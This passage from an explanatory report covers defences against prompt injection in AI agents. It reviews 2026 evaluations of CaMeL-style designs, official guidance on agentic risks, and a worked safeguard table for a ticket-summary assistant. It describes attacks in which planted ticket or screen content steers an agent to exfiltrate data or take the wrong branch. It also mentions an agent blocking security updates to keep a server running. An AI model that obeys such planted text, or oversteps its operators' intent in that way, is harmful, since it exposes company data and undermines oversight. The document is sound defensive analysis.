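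The 67% is the least reliable of these figures, because Tallam and Miller report it second-hand and cite a different paper as its source. The others differ partly because the researchers used different tasks, models and policies. The banking result suggests that the policies account for much of the loss. A company that quotes the smaller loss measured without policies is quoting a figure for a system that doesn't check where data goes.

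The loss also seems to shrink as models improve, since better models make plans that cover more of what could happen. But a support team probably wouldn't keep using an assistant that failed on a third of its requests. If employees switched to an unapproved tool instead, the company would be less safe than before.

### Results from 2026

In the *SecureClaw* comparison, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, the lowest success rate of any system tested. If future attacks resembled those in the test, the true rate would probably be below 0.5%. SecureClaw completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL because its agent can still choose its next step after seeing a result.

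The design in *The LLMbda Calculus* aims to avoid the trade-off. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Garby and colleagues also proved that their interpreter follows its formal rules. A sound design can still have gaps in its implementation. In CaMeL's interpreter, for example, they found cases in which a value kept its trusted label although an untrusted condition had influenced it.

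*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports an agent that let no attack through on AgentDojo, even when the attacker adapted. But the researchers gave it an ideal policy for every task. A company would have to write those policies itself or have a model write them, and a mistake could let an attack through or block legitimate work.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out what to do in each situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted content couldn't add actions, but it could influence which branch the agent took, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

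*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit from this kind of control. Its researchers tested a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks commands before they run, and Progent, which restricts an agent's tools. In nine of ten comparisons, the control made no statistically significant difference to the attack rate. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. Of the defences added in this round of tests, only training the model against planted instructions measurably reduced attacks.

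The simplified version of CaMeL left out the separate interpreter and kept only a check on commands, so this result doesn't refute CaMeL itself. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations. But a company that buys a product described as "CaMeL-style" should ask whether any model that chooses actions can still read outside text. If one can, the product lacks the feature that protected the agents in the other tests.

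Willison points out that such designs don't help end users, who can't change how their assistant works. The developer has to build them in. Until then, a company can get some of the same protection by dividing the work among agents that exchange only fixed-format data. In one pattern Willison describes, a separate agent reads each file and reports only whether the file is relevant.

### Official guidance

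*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, sorts the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** a company checks permissions only at start-up, for example, or doesn't keep agents apart.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, such as blocking security updates to keep a server running.
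- **Structural:** a fault or a malicious component in one part of a system spreads to others.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which agent or decision caused an outcome.

In one scenario in the guidance, a company uses an agent to handle support tickets and adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on earlier permission decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions again on each request and separating the agents better would have limited the damage.

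In their May guidance, the agencies advise companies to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", expand access gradually and prefer actions they can reverse. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also asked for ways to interrupt a running agent. Many companies have already gone well beyond low-risk, non-sensitive tasks by connecting agents to email and customer records.

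The guidance is a sensible checklist, but it doesn't rank its dozens of recommendations or estimate how much any of them achieves. Some are simple, such as denying agents write access to their own logs. Others would take a large engineering effort, such as requiring a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The guidance also suggests using agents to check one another's output, which works better if they run on different models.

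The agencies refer companies to other bodies for more detail. One is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 is separate from its 2025 list for language models, which the agencies say may not cover attacks specific to agents. The agencies also recommend the AI Risk Management Framework and the Zero Trust Architecture from NIST, the US standards institute. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's network. This suits agents well, though a misled agent's request can still pass the check.

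### The ticket summary with safeguards

The support employee from the first example wants an assistant to summarise a customer's open tickets and post the summary to the team channel. Suppose the company applies most of these safeguards. It lists the assistant in its inventory, with the support manager as owner. The assistant has two tokens that expire after an hour, one only for reading tickets and the other only for posting in that channel. Web search is off. The assistant plans its steps before any model reads a ticket, and the employee sees the message before it goes out.

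| What could go wrong | What limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket tells the agent to fetch other data and send it to an outsider | The advance plan, the two narrow tokens and the lack of web search | Faults in the software that enforces them |
| A ticket contains a false claim, which the summary repeats | The employee's check before posting | The employee may not have read the tickets |
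| The summary shows private details to the wrong people | A channel with few members and no outside guests | Neither system checks whether the content suits the readers |
| Another agent reads the channel and follows text from a ticket | Treating the summary as untrusted data | The other agent may not have this protection |
| A thief steals the assistant's tokens from a supplier | Narrow scopes, short lifetimes and revocation | The thief can read tickets until someone notices |

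The company has greatly reduced the risk of data theft through planted text, because the assistant can no longer send anything outside the company. False information is harder to deal with. A customer could write that a manager had already promised a full refund, and the assistant could accurately include that claim in its summary of the ticket. A colleague who read only the summary might then pay the refund. The assistant could reduce this risk by attributing each claim to the person who made it and linking to the original ticket.

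These restrictions make the assistant only slightly less useful here because the task always takes the same few steps. They would limit it much more if the employee asked it to resolve the tickets, since the right action would depend on what each customer had written. The company could let the assistant draft the replies and refunds and have an employee approve each one, but that employee would need enough time to read the tickets.
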